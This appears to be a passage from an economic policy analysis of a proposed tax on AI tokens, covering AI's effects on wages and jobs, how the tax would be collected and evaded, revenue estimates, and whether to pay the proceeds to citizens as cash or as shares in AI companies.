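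AI could still be lowering pay. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks it is pushing wages down without reducing the number of jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*). An accountant who knows that software could do half her work is less likely to push for a raise, so her employer can benefit without firing anyone. *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage* (Hale, 2026) describes research that supports this idea.

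If Slok is right, unemployment is the wrong measure of the harm, and help for people who lose their jobs would not address most of it. But AI's effect on wages is difficult to separate from the effects of inflation and slow hiring, and average pay after inflation was still rising in the third quarter. The evidence on wages is weaker than the evidence on young workers' jobs.

### Forecasts of displacement

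Bridgewater's case depends on AI's future effects. *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*, Jensen's June paper for the firm, described employment as relatively balanced and displacement by AI as a plausible risk. On September 30, Bloomberg reported that Bar Dea was forecasting 18% labor dislocation. Both views can be right if most of the disruption comes after the period the paper covers.

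Goldman's forecast is about half as large. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers and slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3%. Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. In August 2025, he and a colleague made the same assumption but estimated displacement at 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%.

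In June, Briggs said the 9%, or 15 million people over a decade, would be "reallocated to new positions". By October he was using the same number but calling these workers displaced, which sounds much more like mass layoffs.

"Dislocation" is at least as vague. Bar Dea's 18% of the same workforce is about 30 million people. If dislocation includes everyone who has to change jobs over a decade, that is 3 million people a year, in an economy where employers hire more than 5 million a month. If it means people who lose their jobs within three years and can't find another, unemployment would rise to around 22%, close to its peak in the Great Depression. A small program of wage insurance and training might be enough in the first case but not the second.

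In May 2025, Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. One year later, neither had happened on anything like that scale, but the forecast period runs until 2030.

The timing of job losses could matter more than the total number. Briggs found that routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator jobs, held steady as a share of employment while the economy was growing. Their share fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

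The 15 million workers Goldman estimates AI will displace would add about 8% to the normal number of layoffs if the losses were spread evenly over a decade, or about 40% if a recession squeezed them all into two years. Companies may be waiting for a downturn before they restructure, so low unemployment today is only mildly reassuring.

The effects could also be small. Dynan and colleagues note that the official budget projections assume AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. They also cite research showing that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity and computers. AI might also narrow the pay gap between workers by helping less educated people most, in which case inequality could fall even if nobody received shares.

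### Findings that would favor shares, cash or neither

If labour's share of income, net of depreciation, kept falling for several more years, that would be a good reason to give people capital. The case would be stronger if inflation and unemployment were low at the time, and if the share fell fastest in the industries that use AI most. But a permanent basic income that grew with output could meet the same need, so the decline would be a stronger argument against temporary help than against a UBI.

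The case for Bridgewater's plan also requires evidence that the leading AI companies keep a large part of the profits instead of losing them to the businesses that use AI.

Cash would help workers more than shares if a recession brought a wave of layoffs and hiring and the labor share then recovered. Goldman's research suggests that the damage to workers could well begin with such layoffs. Stock prices usually fall in recessions, so many people would lose their jobs just when their shares were worth least. A temporary payment to the unemployed would be enough if they found similar work within a year or two. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a November paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the scale of job loss is no reason to delay help for workers.

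If wages fell but people kept their jobs, that would favor payments or shares for everyone over programs for the unemployed. If pay started rising as fast as productivity again and young people found work in new occupations, AI would not be a reason to adopt citizen shares or a UBI. It would not be a reason either if labour's share of income fell equally in industries with and without AI, because stronger unions or more competition between employers would then be a better remedy.

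The future that Trammell and Patel describe would show up first in the making of machines. In an interview with Forethought, a research organization, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. One sign would be a steep fall in the human work needed to build a robot or a data center. AI is currently creating a lot of this work. Goldman estimates that data centers have pushed construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend, more than all the layoffs that companies have blamed on AI.

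## Can a tax on AI use raise the money?

Even if AI is moving income to owners, Bridgewater's plan can't change much unless the token tax raises a lot of money. Bridgewater's estimate of up to $600 billion by 2030 depends on how much AI use the government could tax, how much customers would cut back, and how many would find a way around the tax.

### From the customer's bill to the Treasury

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), three researchers at Oxford, describe in *Position* how a government could collect a token tax. An AI company that sells the use of a model would owe the government a percentage of what it charges for tokens, for example 10%. The owner of the computers that run the model, often a cloud provider, would keep its own record of the tokens, calculate the tax and report it to the government.

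The cloud provider is involved because an AI company could cheat. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so the company could report the lowest count. It could leave out the tokens a model produces while reasoning, which customers often don't see. It could also claim that a cheap model did work that an expensive one had done.

Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of audit. The cloud provider first tries to verify the token count from its own logs, without looking inside the model. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. If the average request takes 6,000 tokens and a company reports 1,000, the company pays tax on 6,000. As a last resort, auditors examine how the model produced its answers. Nobody has yet made the first two stages reliable, so for now the government would need the third, which AI companies would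 resist to protect their trade secrets.

A tax on the price may not need most of these measures. Business customers deduct what they spend on AI from their taxable profits, so the tax authority can compare their records with the seller's. If insurers deduct $100 million for a developer's services and the developer reports $80 million of sales to them, auditors can investigate the difference. HedgeCo.Net reports that critics doubt metering AI use is practical, but metering matters much less when invoices are accurate. Relying on cloud providers also has a weakness, because Google and Microsoft both run data centers and develop models. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company that does both, which would leave it checking itself.

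The tax would be due where the customer is, wherever the model runs. A company in Ohio would owe American tax on its use of a Chinese model, and an AI company couldn't escape the tax by moving its data center abroad. A multinational might still have its Irish subsidiary buy the AI and send the results to Ohio, so the law would have to cover dealings within a corporate group. The United States would also collect nothing on sales to customers abroad, even when the seller is American.

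Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another. A student would pay the full rate on a chatbot subscription, while an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay nothing. Bridgewater could hardly accept this exemption, because it would remove much of the revenue and preserve AI's tax advantage over human workers.

### Use without a bill

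A company can avoid the tax by downloading an open model, which anyone may copy, and running it on its own machines. Suppose a bank pays $1 million a year for AI services and could do the same work in-house for $1.2 million. With a 35% tax, the service costs $1.35 million, so the bank saves $150,000 by switching. The government collects nothing, and the work uses $200,000 more in resources than necessary. At the 10% rate that Weinberg favors, the service would cost $1.1 million and the bank would keep buying it. The rate therefore affects how much AI use is taxed, as well as how much tax that use brings in.

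To find in-house AI use, Irwin and colleagues suggest research on an international register of advanced chips and on hardware that could let an auditor check what the chips have been doing. Taxing electricity would be simpler. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a fee on the power that large AI data centers use, and the fee would apply whether or not anyone sold the tokens. But a bank's server room might be too small for the fee to cover, and utilities don't monitor electricity that a data center generates on site.

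When AI is sold as part of another product, the seller can reduce the tax by assigning less of the total price to the AI. Suppose a software company charges $50 a month for an office package and $60 once it adds an AI assistant. A 35% tax on the extra $10 is $3.50. If the company instead prices the package at $58 and the assistant at $2, the tax falls to $0.70. The government can prevent this by taxing the software company when it buys tokens from a developer, but not if the company uses its own model. Many people also use free AI services funded by advertising, and a tax on the price users pay would raise nothing from them.

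AI companies' use of their own models is harder still to tax. If everyone else pays 35% and they don't, they have a reason to expand into other industries. An AI company that opened an accounting firm could use untaxed AI to compete with accountants who pay the tax. The government could tax the company's own use at the price outsiders pay, but the company would argue that a customer that large would have got a discount.

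Representative Casar's bill deals with part of this problem. At current levels of unemployment, it would charge a company 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The revenue would include certain transactions between affiliated companies, which helps when one part of a corporate group bills another but may not help when a developer's own engineers use its model.

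### A percentage or a fixed sum

A fixed charge per token would avoid arguments about prices, but a token isn't a standard unit like a gallon. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) point out in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that the same prompt can produce different token counts in ChatGPT and Claude, and that companies can change how they count. A developer that made each token cover twice as much text would halve its tax. The number of tokens in a sentence also depends on its language, so Irwin and colleagues want separate rates for different languages and model families.

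Tokens also differ a lot in value. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 5% to the price of a model that costs $20 per million and doubles the price of one that costs $1. The charge would therefore fall hardest on simple, cheap uses.

The difference grows as AI gets cheaper. In the example below, the seller's price falls from $10 per million tokens to $1, and customers spend the same total whatever the price. The government charges either 35% of the seller's price or a fixed $3.50 per million tokens, which are equal at first.

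| | Before | After, 35% tax | After, fixed tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | $1 |
| Tax per million | $3.50 | $0.35 | $3.50 |
| Customer's price per million | $13.50 | $1.35 | $4.50 |
| Tokens sold | 100 million | 1,000 million | 300 million |
| Tax revenue | $350 | $350 | $1,050 |

The fixed tax raises three times as much, but it now equals 350% of the price and prevents most of the growth in use. The percentage tax lets use grow tenfold, but its revenue stays level only because customers spend everything they save from lower prices on more AI. If they used only five times as many tokens, revenue would fall by half.

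Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax tracks the value of displaced work better than a tax on computation. If a developer halves the computation needed to write the code for a website, a tax on computation also halves, but the code still contains the same number of tokens. This argument holds for a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the bill, which falls whenever the price does.

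A percentage tax may raise the least money when AI is cheap enough to replace the most people. A clerk who earns $60,000 a year and the clerk's employer together pay $9,180 in payroll tax. If AI does the same work for $6,000 a year, a 35% token tax raises $2,100. The token tax would replace the lost payroll tax only if the AI cost more than about $26,000 a year. The government collects more tax overall if the clerk soon finds a similar job, but the plan is meant for a future in which many clerks don't find one.

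### Testing the $600 billion

Raising $600 billion in one year would take $1.7 trillion of taxable spending after customers have reacted to the tax. Their reaction depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. If AI companies pass on the whole tax, the price rises by 35%. At an elasticity of 1, use then falls by 26%, and customers' total spending, including the tax, stays the same. The government gets $35 of every $135 they spend, so it raises $600 billion only if they would have spent $2.3 trillion without the tax.

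| Elasticity | Fall in use | Untaxed spending needed to raise $600 billion | Revenue from $1 trillion of untaxed spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $1.7 trillion | $350 billion |
| 0.5 | 14% | $2.0 trillion | $301 billion |
| 1 | 26% | $2.3 trillion | $259 billion |
| 2 | 45% | $3.1 trillion | $192 billion |

A tax would probably reduce taxable AI use by a larger percentage than total AI use, because a bank that switched to running AI on its own machines would stop paying the tax while using as much AI as before.

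Current revenue is far below any of these amounts. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. If all their customers were American and the elasticity were 1, the tax would raise about $26 billion a year from the two companies' sales.

Revenue would have to grow 23-fold to reach $2.3 trillion by July 2030, which means more than doubling every year. Other companies also sell AI, but if they sold as much as those two combined and only half of all sales were to Americans, the taxable total would still be $100 billion and the required growth would be the same.

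Older forecasts were well below this. In its *Technology Report 2025*, the consulting firm Bain & Company estimated that AI companies worldwide would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for computing power, and would fall about $800 billion short. That implies annual revenue of about $1.2 trillion. Even if the United States could tax all of it, a 35% rate would raise only about $310 billion at an elasticity of 1.

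However, forecasts of AI revenue have a poor record, and most have been too low. Todd notes that superforecasters, people chosen for their past accuracy, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach only $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July. So $2.3 trillion shouldn't be ruled out, but it would require several more years of extraordinary growth, mostly from customers whom the United States can tax.

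The estimate looks much more plausible as a total for 2027 through 2030. If taxable spending without the tax were $150 billion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would total $2.25 trillion over the four years, and the tax would raise $583 billion at an elasticity of 1. The estimate is still optimistic, but not wildly so, given that Bridgewater presents it as a maximum.

The token tax would also add less to federal revenue than it collected, because it would reduce receipts from existing taxes. Businesses would deduct it from their profits, and some would pay lower wages. Congress's revenue estimators usually assume that these losses offset between a fifth and a quarter of what a new excise tax collects. A token tax that collected $600 billion would then add about $450 billion to $480 billion to federal revenue.

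### Who would end up poorer

An AI company or cloud provider would send the tax to the Treasury, but others might bear the cost. Economists call the question of who bears a tax "tax incidence."

If several companies sell similar models at little more than cost, none of them can afford to absorb a 35% tax, and the price of a $100 service rises to $135. A company with a wide profit margin and customers who might leave could cut its own price to $85. The customer would then pay $114.75 including tax, which is $14.75 more than before, and the company would earn $15 less on each sale.

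AI companies and the owners of data centers would probably bear more of the tax at first. When data centers are full, raising customers' prices would leave some machines idle, so providers would do better to cut their own price to about $74, which would keep the customer's price at $100 with the tax. Over several years, lower returns would lead investors to build fewer data centers, and customers' prices would rise. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total before and after that rise, so the government collects the same amount.

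Business customers then have to cover their share of the tax. If every insurer uses AI, they can all raise their premiums, and households pay. A manufacturer whose foreign competitors don't owe the tax can't easily raise its prices, so it earns less or holds down pay. Irwin and colleagues compare the effect to that of tariffs and warn that people who can barely afford AI may lose access to it. They don't estimate how much of the tax companies would pass on, but they recommend simulations to find out.

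A tax on AI use could help some workers and hurt others, because it applies equally whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. A claims clerk whom AI could just about replace would become cheaper relative to AI and might keep the job. But a programmer who gets twice as much done with AI would get less done if the employer rationed tokens, which would hurt the programmer's pay.

The effect of Bridgewater's plan depends heavily on who ultimately pays the tax. If consumers pay most of it, ordinary households will in effect be using their own money to buy shares from wealthy investors. If AI companies pay most of it, their share prices will fall, and each dollar of tax revenue will buy more stock.

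### Taxing a tool that businesses use

The standard objection is that a tax like this distorts how businesses work. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government able to tax all consumption should generally not tax the inputs to production. Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims for $100 with AI or $120 with staff. A 35% tax raises the cost of AI to $135, so the insurer uses staff. The work then takes $20 more in resources, and the government collects no token tax.

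The tax can also be charged more than once along a supply chain. If a developer sells $100 of tokens to a software company, the tax brings the software company's cost to $135. The software company adds $50 of its own work and sells the result as an AI service, and a second tax raises the customer's price to about $250. If one company did both steps, the customer would pay about $203. The tax would therefore favor large companies that do both steps themselves, unless the software company got a credit for the tax it had already paid, as businesses do under a value-added tax.

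Bunn and Muresianu argue that taxes on tokens or computing would penalize companies for adopting new technology. They also think such taxes would be a step backward. The early United States relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because officials could collect money more easily at ports and distilleries than from every household. Better technology later let the government tax income and consumption broadly.

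Bridgewater's point about payroll tax partly answers this objection, because the tax system already distorts the choice between people and machines. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates, who also favors a tax on tokens and robots, says the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". If taxes on wages remain, some tax on AI could make businesses' choices more efficient, but it is unclear how large that tax should be.

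The table compares a $100,000 salary with $100,000 of AI services. It assumes that $40,000 of the AI bill pays American workers at the provider and its suppliers, and $20,000 is profit. The remaining $40,000 buys foreign chips and other things on which the United States collects no tax. The workers' pay is taxed at 26%, the same rate as the employee's salary, and the profit is taxed at the 21% corporate rate.

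| | Employee | AI without a token tax | AI with a 35% token tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the employer | $107,650 | $100,000 | $135,000 |
| Federal tax | $28,500 | $14,600 | $49,600 |
| Tax as a share of the cost | 26% | 15% | 37% |

On these assumptions, a token tax of about 16% would treat the two equally. The fair rate is lower still because payroll taxes also earn workers a Social Security pension, which makes them partly a form of saving. So there is a decent case for a token tax, but at less than half of Bridgewater's rate.

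People sometimes overstate how much the tax system favors machines. About 85% of US federal revenue comes from taxing people and their work, according to The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good*, but that figure includes income tax on dividends and capital gains.

Wamhoff and colleagues compare a company that buys a $500,000 machine with a ten-year loan and deducts the whole price in the first year with one that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years and deducts the wages as it pays them. Both save $105,000 in corporate tax, but at 5% interest the machine buyer's saving is worth about $20,000 more because it comes earlier. That advantage comes from the loan, since a company that pays cash for a machine deducts the money when it spends it, as it does with wages. Customers who buy AI by the token also deduct the cost as they pay, though tax breaks for data centers may make their tokens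 cheaper.

### Bridgewater's warning to its clients

In the July note that warned clients about regulation and the return on capital, Jensen and his fellow investment chiefs also wrote that government involvement could slow AI's adoption and progress. According to *桥水联席CIO警告：政府干预或会增加AI投资不确定性* (2026), an article on Eastmoney, they argued that greater uncertainty for long-term investors could be enough to disrupt spending on AI. They added that the expansion depends on investors' willingness to fund construction that now requires a lot of capital.

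The warning was about regulation, but a 35% tax would lower returns more directly than most safety rules. Imagine a data center that costs $1 billion and brings in $500 million a year. Running costs and wear take $350 million, which leaves $150 million, a return of 15%. If the owner had to absorb the whole tax, revenue after tax would drop to $370 million and the return to 2%. Nobody would build another data center until customers' prices rose.

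An investment firm can, without contradicting itself, tell clients that a policy would cost them money and still think the country needs it. A tax rate set in law years ahead also creates less uncertainty than having officials review each new model. If the government used the revenue to buy new shares in AI companies, the companies would get the money back as capital, although new data centers would still earn lower returns.

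The day after the note to clients, Jensen said on Bridgewater's quarterly call that regulation, adoption difficulties and cheaper models all threatened the leading AI labs' revenue growth. The token tax depends on that revenue growing enormously, but it would itself slow adoption and encourage customers to move to cheaper models. If the $600 billion revenue estimate leaves out those effects, it is too high.

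### Raising the same money from owners

A government that expects wages to shrink has good reason to look for other things to tax. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how much taxable pay shrinks when tax rates rise. In the toy economy, AI raised the capital share from 40% to 55%. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of output to 37%. This is a reason to tax consumption or capital, but not a reason to tax tokens rather than other things the government could tax.

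A tax on profits would reach an insurer that saves money with AI as well as the developer that sells it. In 2024 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that each extra percentage point on the corporate tax rate would raise about $14 billion a year. Bridgewater's figure is $150 billion a year if its $600 billion is a four-year total. Raising that much would take about 11 points, which would bring the rate from 21% to 32%, still below the 35% that applied until 2017. However, AI developers that make losses would pay nothing, and companies would have more reason to move profits abroad. Wamhoff and colleagues suggest a robust minimum tax on offshore profits to discourage this.

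Taxes on capital gains could reach the wealth in those loss-making companies. Senator Ron Wyden's *Billionaires Income Tax Act* would tax gains on publicly traded shares every year instead of at sale. At today's top rate of 23.8%, a founder whose shares rose by $1 billion would owe $238 million. Owners of assets that are hard to value each year could still wait until they sold, but would pay extra to cancel the benefit of waiting. The revenue would rise and fall with the stock market, leaving a government that relied on it short of money after a crash.

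If the aim is to own shares, the simplest method is to collect the tax in shares, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose. A one-time tax paid in new shares could give the public a 4% stake at once, worth $600 billion if the leading AI companies were worth $15 trillion. Nobody would have to meter tokens or decide how much of a software subscription is AI. The share tax wouldn't remove AI's tax advantage over human workers, but a separate token tax of 10% or 15% could remove most of it. A bank would have much less reason to buy its own machines to avoid that tax than to avoid a higher one.

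## What the same money gives people as shares and as cash

The token tax would raise $600 billion a year on the more generous reading of Bridgewater's estimate. If the government divided that equally among about 270 million American adults, each would get about $2,200 a year. Including children would lower the amount to about $1,760 per person.

As cash, $2,200 a year is $185 a month, which pays for some groceries but not rent. A UBI of $1,000 a month for the same adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, and the tax could fund just over two months of it.

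The first year's grant produces far less income as shares than as cash. If people receive 4% of their holding's value each year, $2,200 of stock pays $89, or about $7 a month. Large American companies pay dividends of only about 1%, so the rest would have to come from selling a few shares each year. At the end of the year, though, the shareholder still owns nearly all of the stock, while the cash recipient has probably spent the money.

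If the $600 billion is instead a total for the four years from 2027, the amounts per person are a quarter as large.

| Per adult | $600 billion a year | $600 billion over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | $2,222 | $556 |
| Grant as monthly cash | $185 | $46 |
| Share of a $1,000 monthly UBI | 19% | 5% |
| Yearly payout from the first grant of shares, at 4% | $89 | $22 |
| Value of four grants of shares, with a 5% return reinvested | $9,600 | $2,400 |
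| Yearly payout from those shares, at 4% | $383 | $96 |

### When the shares catch up

The cash payment stays the same from year to year, while the shares accumulate. To find out when the shares bring in as much as the cash, call the yearly grant C and the return after inflation r. Each person gets a grant at the end of every year and reinvests everything the shares earn. After n years, the first grant has grown for n − 1 years, the second for n − 2, and so on. Together they are worth:

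C × ((1 + r)^n − 1) / r

One year's return on that holding is r times as much, or C × ((1 + r)^n − 1). It equals the cash grant C when:

(1 + r)^n = 2

The yearly return on the shares therefore matches the yearly cash payment after as many years as it takes money to double, which is about 14 years at a return of 5% and about 10 years at 7%. The wait is the same for a grant of $556 a year as for $2,222, as long as the grants continue. If they stopped after four years, a person with $2,400 of shares earning 5% would have to reinvest the returns for another 31 years before the yearly return reached $556.

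People who reinvest everything get no income from the shares while they wait. If they spend a 4% payout each year, their holding grows more slowly, and the payout takes about 22 years to match the cash if the shares return 5%, or 19 years if they return 7%.

A 25-year-old has time for the shares to catch up with the cash. At a 5% annual return, they do so when she is 39 and has about $44,000 of stock. By 65 she has about $268,000, and a 4% payout gives her $10,700 a year. That is a substantial addition to a pension, but it requires 40 years of large purchases and good returns. If the leading AI companies are worth $15 trillion today and also grow by 5% a year, citizens would own half of them after about 20 years. The government would probably have to start buying other companies long before she retired.

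For someone who is 60, the shares catch up with the cash at 74. If he retires at 67, he has about $18,000 of stock paying $60 a month, while the cash plan would have paid him $185 a month since he was 60. He would do much better if older people could sell their shares freely. Paine's idea of giving capital to the young and an income to the old fits these numbers well.

Neither the shares nor the cash does much for someone who loses a $60,000-a-year job next year. A single grant of shares pays $7 a month, and selling it brings in less than two weeks' salary. The cash provides $185 every month, but that is under 4% of the lost salary.

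### Shares that people can sell at once

Shares look much worse than cash for many people only if a rule makes them wait a long time to sell. Suppose one woman gets $2,222 in cash and her neighbor gets $2,222 of stock that can be sold the same day. The neighbor can sell her stock for cash, and the first woman can use her cash to buy the stock, so the two grants are worth the same apart from small trading costs and any difference in tax.

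The 25-year-old would have the same $268,000 if the government sent her cash and she put it all into the same companies, so the figure doesn't favor shares over cash. Many people wouldn't invest all the cash that way, and many who received stock wouldn't get around to selling it. That difference comes from how people behave, and the gift itself is worth the same in either form.

A limit on sales makes the shares worth less than cash to anyone who needs money. Someone with $2,222 of credit card debt at 20% interest could pay it off with $2,222 in cash. If he gets the same amount in shares, has to hold them for five years, and they return 5% a year, they grow to $2,836 while the debt grows to $5,529. To him, the locked shares are worth about $1,140 in cash today. Someone without debts who would have saved the money anyway loses almost nothing from the limit, so it hurts poorer people most.

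Shares make people's wealth depend on how well a few AI companies do. People who are able to sell can move the money into a broad fund or a bank account. Otherwise, the officials who choose the companies also decide how much risk everyone takes.

Shares that people can sell immediately would reduce politicians' control over the money, as Jensen wants, but so would a cash grant once it's in someone's bank account. Restricting sales of the shares would give some of that control back to Congress.

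### Which AI companies the government could buy

By December 2026, anyone could buy shares in most of the leading American AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia had been on the stock market for years. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic began trading on November 19.

OpenAI is the main exception. It filed confidentially for a listing on June 8, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). Until it lists, the government could buy its shares only in a private deal.

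A listed company may have only a small fraction of its shares for sale. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest stock market debut ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) values the company at $1.58 trillion on December 3, when the price was $121.04, which implies about 13 billion shares in total. Investors in the offering therefore bought only about 7.5% of the company. The true figure may be lower, because CBS News reported a value of more than $2 trillion at a lower share price, perhaps by counting stock that employees have yet to receive.

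At the December 3 price, the shares from the offering were worth about $119 billion, so a government with $150 billion could have bought all of them. Companies usually forbid early investors and employees from selling their shares for some months after a listing, so more shares will come onto the market once they can sell.

Many Americans already own shares in some of these AI companies through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a published list. Each list has its own rules for adding new companies.

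| Company | On the stock market | In the Nasdaq-100 | In the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | For years | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | Since June 2026 | Yes | June 2027 at the earliest |
| Anthropic | Since November 2026 | From December 21, 2026 | November 2027 at the earliest |
| OpenAI | Not yet | No | No |

The Nasdaq-100 covers the largest nonfinancial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, and it now admits big newcomers after as few as 15 trading days. The S&P 500, which many retirement savers' funds follow, takes longer. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), which runs the index, considered special treatment for giant companies but decided against it in June. A newcomer must have traded for 12 months and made a profit both in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. At least 10% of its shares must also be available to the public, a requirement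 Anthropic would probably not meet today. S&P relaxed the rules for its total stock market indexes, which can now add a company like Anthropic within weeks.

Someone with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund at the end of 2025 had about $2,500 in the five older companies in the table. Through them, the fund also owned a little of the newer ones. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Alphabet and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic.

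A total-market fund can own Anthropic directly, but Anthropic would be a small part of it. These funds weight companies by the value of the shares available to the public. American households alone own about $65 trillion of stock, so Anthropic's available shares are less than 0.2% of the market. A $10,000 investment in the fund therefore includes less than $20 of Anthropic.

*How to share the AI windfall*, a column The Economist published in May 2026, points out that savers in index funds don't have to pick winners, because successful companies automatically become a larger part of the portfolio. It suggests that governments worried about inequality could try to increase the shareholdings of poorer people. Gelbwaser and colleagues propose something similar through household saving. Bridgewater's plan has the advantage that it would reach people who can't save, but the government could give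 them an ordinary index fund just as easily as shares in a handful of AI companies.

Small investors can also buy shares directly when a company lists. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for these investors. That was about $16 billion of stock, or $60 per American adult, and only people with spare money could buy it.

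### What the purchases would do to share prices

The purchase date can greatly affect how many shares a grant buys. A grant of $2,222 would have bought 27 Anthropic shares at the offer price, 20 when trading opened, and 18 on December 3. The government's own buying would also move the price.

Index funds are a useful comparison, because they have to buy a company when it joins their index, whatever the price. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) reports that the bank Berenberg expected such funds to buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic in its first month. A separate estimate put the purchases at 29% of the shares in the offering. Carsten Hesse of Berenberg thought the price would come under slightly less pressure than SpaceX's had, because some funds would buy a few trading days later. Under Bridgewater's plan, the government would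 buy $50 billion of stock every month if the estimate is yearly, or $12.5 billion if it is cumulative. It would spread the money over several companies but keep buying for years.

It is uncertain how much this would raise share prices. Anthropic's shares rose about 2% in after-hours trading when Nasdaq announced that the company would join its index, a change that could lead funds to buy about $6 billion of stock, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). But this is weak evidence, because investors had known the likely date for more than two weeks and the stock had already risen about 8% that day for other reasons.

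Estimates of how much purchases raise stock prices vary widely. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that each dollar investors move into the stock market raises its total value by about $5. Studies of individual companies generally find an effect closer to $1, since investors who think a stock has become too expensive can sell it and buy a similar one. The effect for a group of AI companies is probably somewhere in between. If the group is worth $15 trillion, $600 billion of purchases would add between $600 billion and $3 trillion to its value, a rise of 4% to 20%.

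Most of that gain would go to existing shareholders who didn't sell. After a 20% rise, the public's $600 billion would buy 3.3% of the companies instead of 4%. Prices might also jump as soon as Congress passed the law, because investors would expect years of government purchases.

The rise in share prices depends on citizens keeping the shares. If everyone sold at once, the market would have to absorb as much stock as the government had just bought, and prices would fall back. The plan would then amount to a cash grant, less trading costs. A rule against selling would therefore support AI share prices as well as keep people invested.

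### Is the plan a subsidy to the AI industry?

Critics cited by HedgeCo.Net asked whether the purchases would amount to more public support for AI companies. The subsidy is whatever the government pays above the price the shares would otherwise have had, plus any resulting rise in the value of the shares that other people keep. Buying shares at a fair price isn't a subsidy in itself, because an investor who sells $1 billion of stock for $1 billion is no richer than before.

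New shares help the companies more directly, because the money goes to them. Anthropic's offering and SpaceX's $75 billion offering together raised about $156 billion. Even on the cumulative reading, Bridgewater's plan would provide nearly that much every year. On the yearly reading, it would provide almost four times as much, making the government by far the industry's most important source of new capital. AI companies could bargain hard with the government because it would be legally required to spend the money.

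Buying existing shares raises a different problem, because a large and steady public buyer would make it easier for founders and early investors to sell large holdings without pushing the price down. Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026) reports campaigners' fear that, without new taxes, AI companies' stock market listings will entrench billionaire insiders.

A supporter of the plan can reply that the token tax falls on the same industry, so the government would only be giving back what it had taken. That is true to the extent that AI companies bear the tax. If they absorb half of it, they lose $300 billion a year, and investors will pay less for their shares because they expect the loss to continue. That could easily outweigh any increase in share prices from the government's purchases. But the critics are largely right if customers pay nearly all of the tax, because the companies would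 then lose some sales but keep most of their profits, and their owners would also benefit from the purchases.

The two effects wouldn't cancel out for every company, even if they did for the industry as a whole. A small developer would have to charge its customers the tax but might not count as a "leading" company whose shares the government would buy. The plan would favor the biggest companies over their smaller competitors, even though Bridgewater worries about concentrated power in AI.

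The government could reduce the subsidy by buying slowly, or by buying a fund that covers the whole market. With the fund, any rise in prices would mostly benefit shareholders in other industries. That is not much better for people who own no stock, but the plan would no longer favor AI companies.

### Taking the shares instead

A tax that companies pay in their own stock avoids most of this, because the government doesn't buy the shares. If AI companies worth $15 trillion issued enough new shares to give the public 4%, each adult's stake would be worth $2,222, the same as a year of purchases under Bridgewater's plan. If the government also had a token tax, it could pay out that revenue in cash, so each adult could have $2,222 in shares and $185 a month.

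Existing shareholders would lose 4% of their holdings. Sanders's bill would take far more from them. If his fund were worth $7 trillion, each adult's part would be worth about $26,000, but nobody could sell their part.

*How to share the AI windfall* argues that handing out shares is similar in principle to redistributing the proceeds of a well-designed corporate tax, because both give citizens a claim on companies' earnings. The comparison works well for shares that the government takes. If a company earns $100 billion, a 4% stake is a claim on $4 billion, the same amount a 4% tax on profits would raise. But when the government buys shares, the public has already paid the market price for those future profits, so the comparison doesn't work. Under Bridgewater's plan, all the redistribution happens through the token tax, and the purchases only determine what form the money takes.

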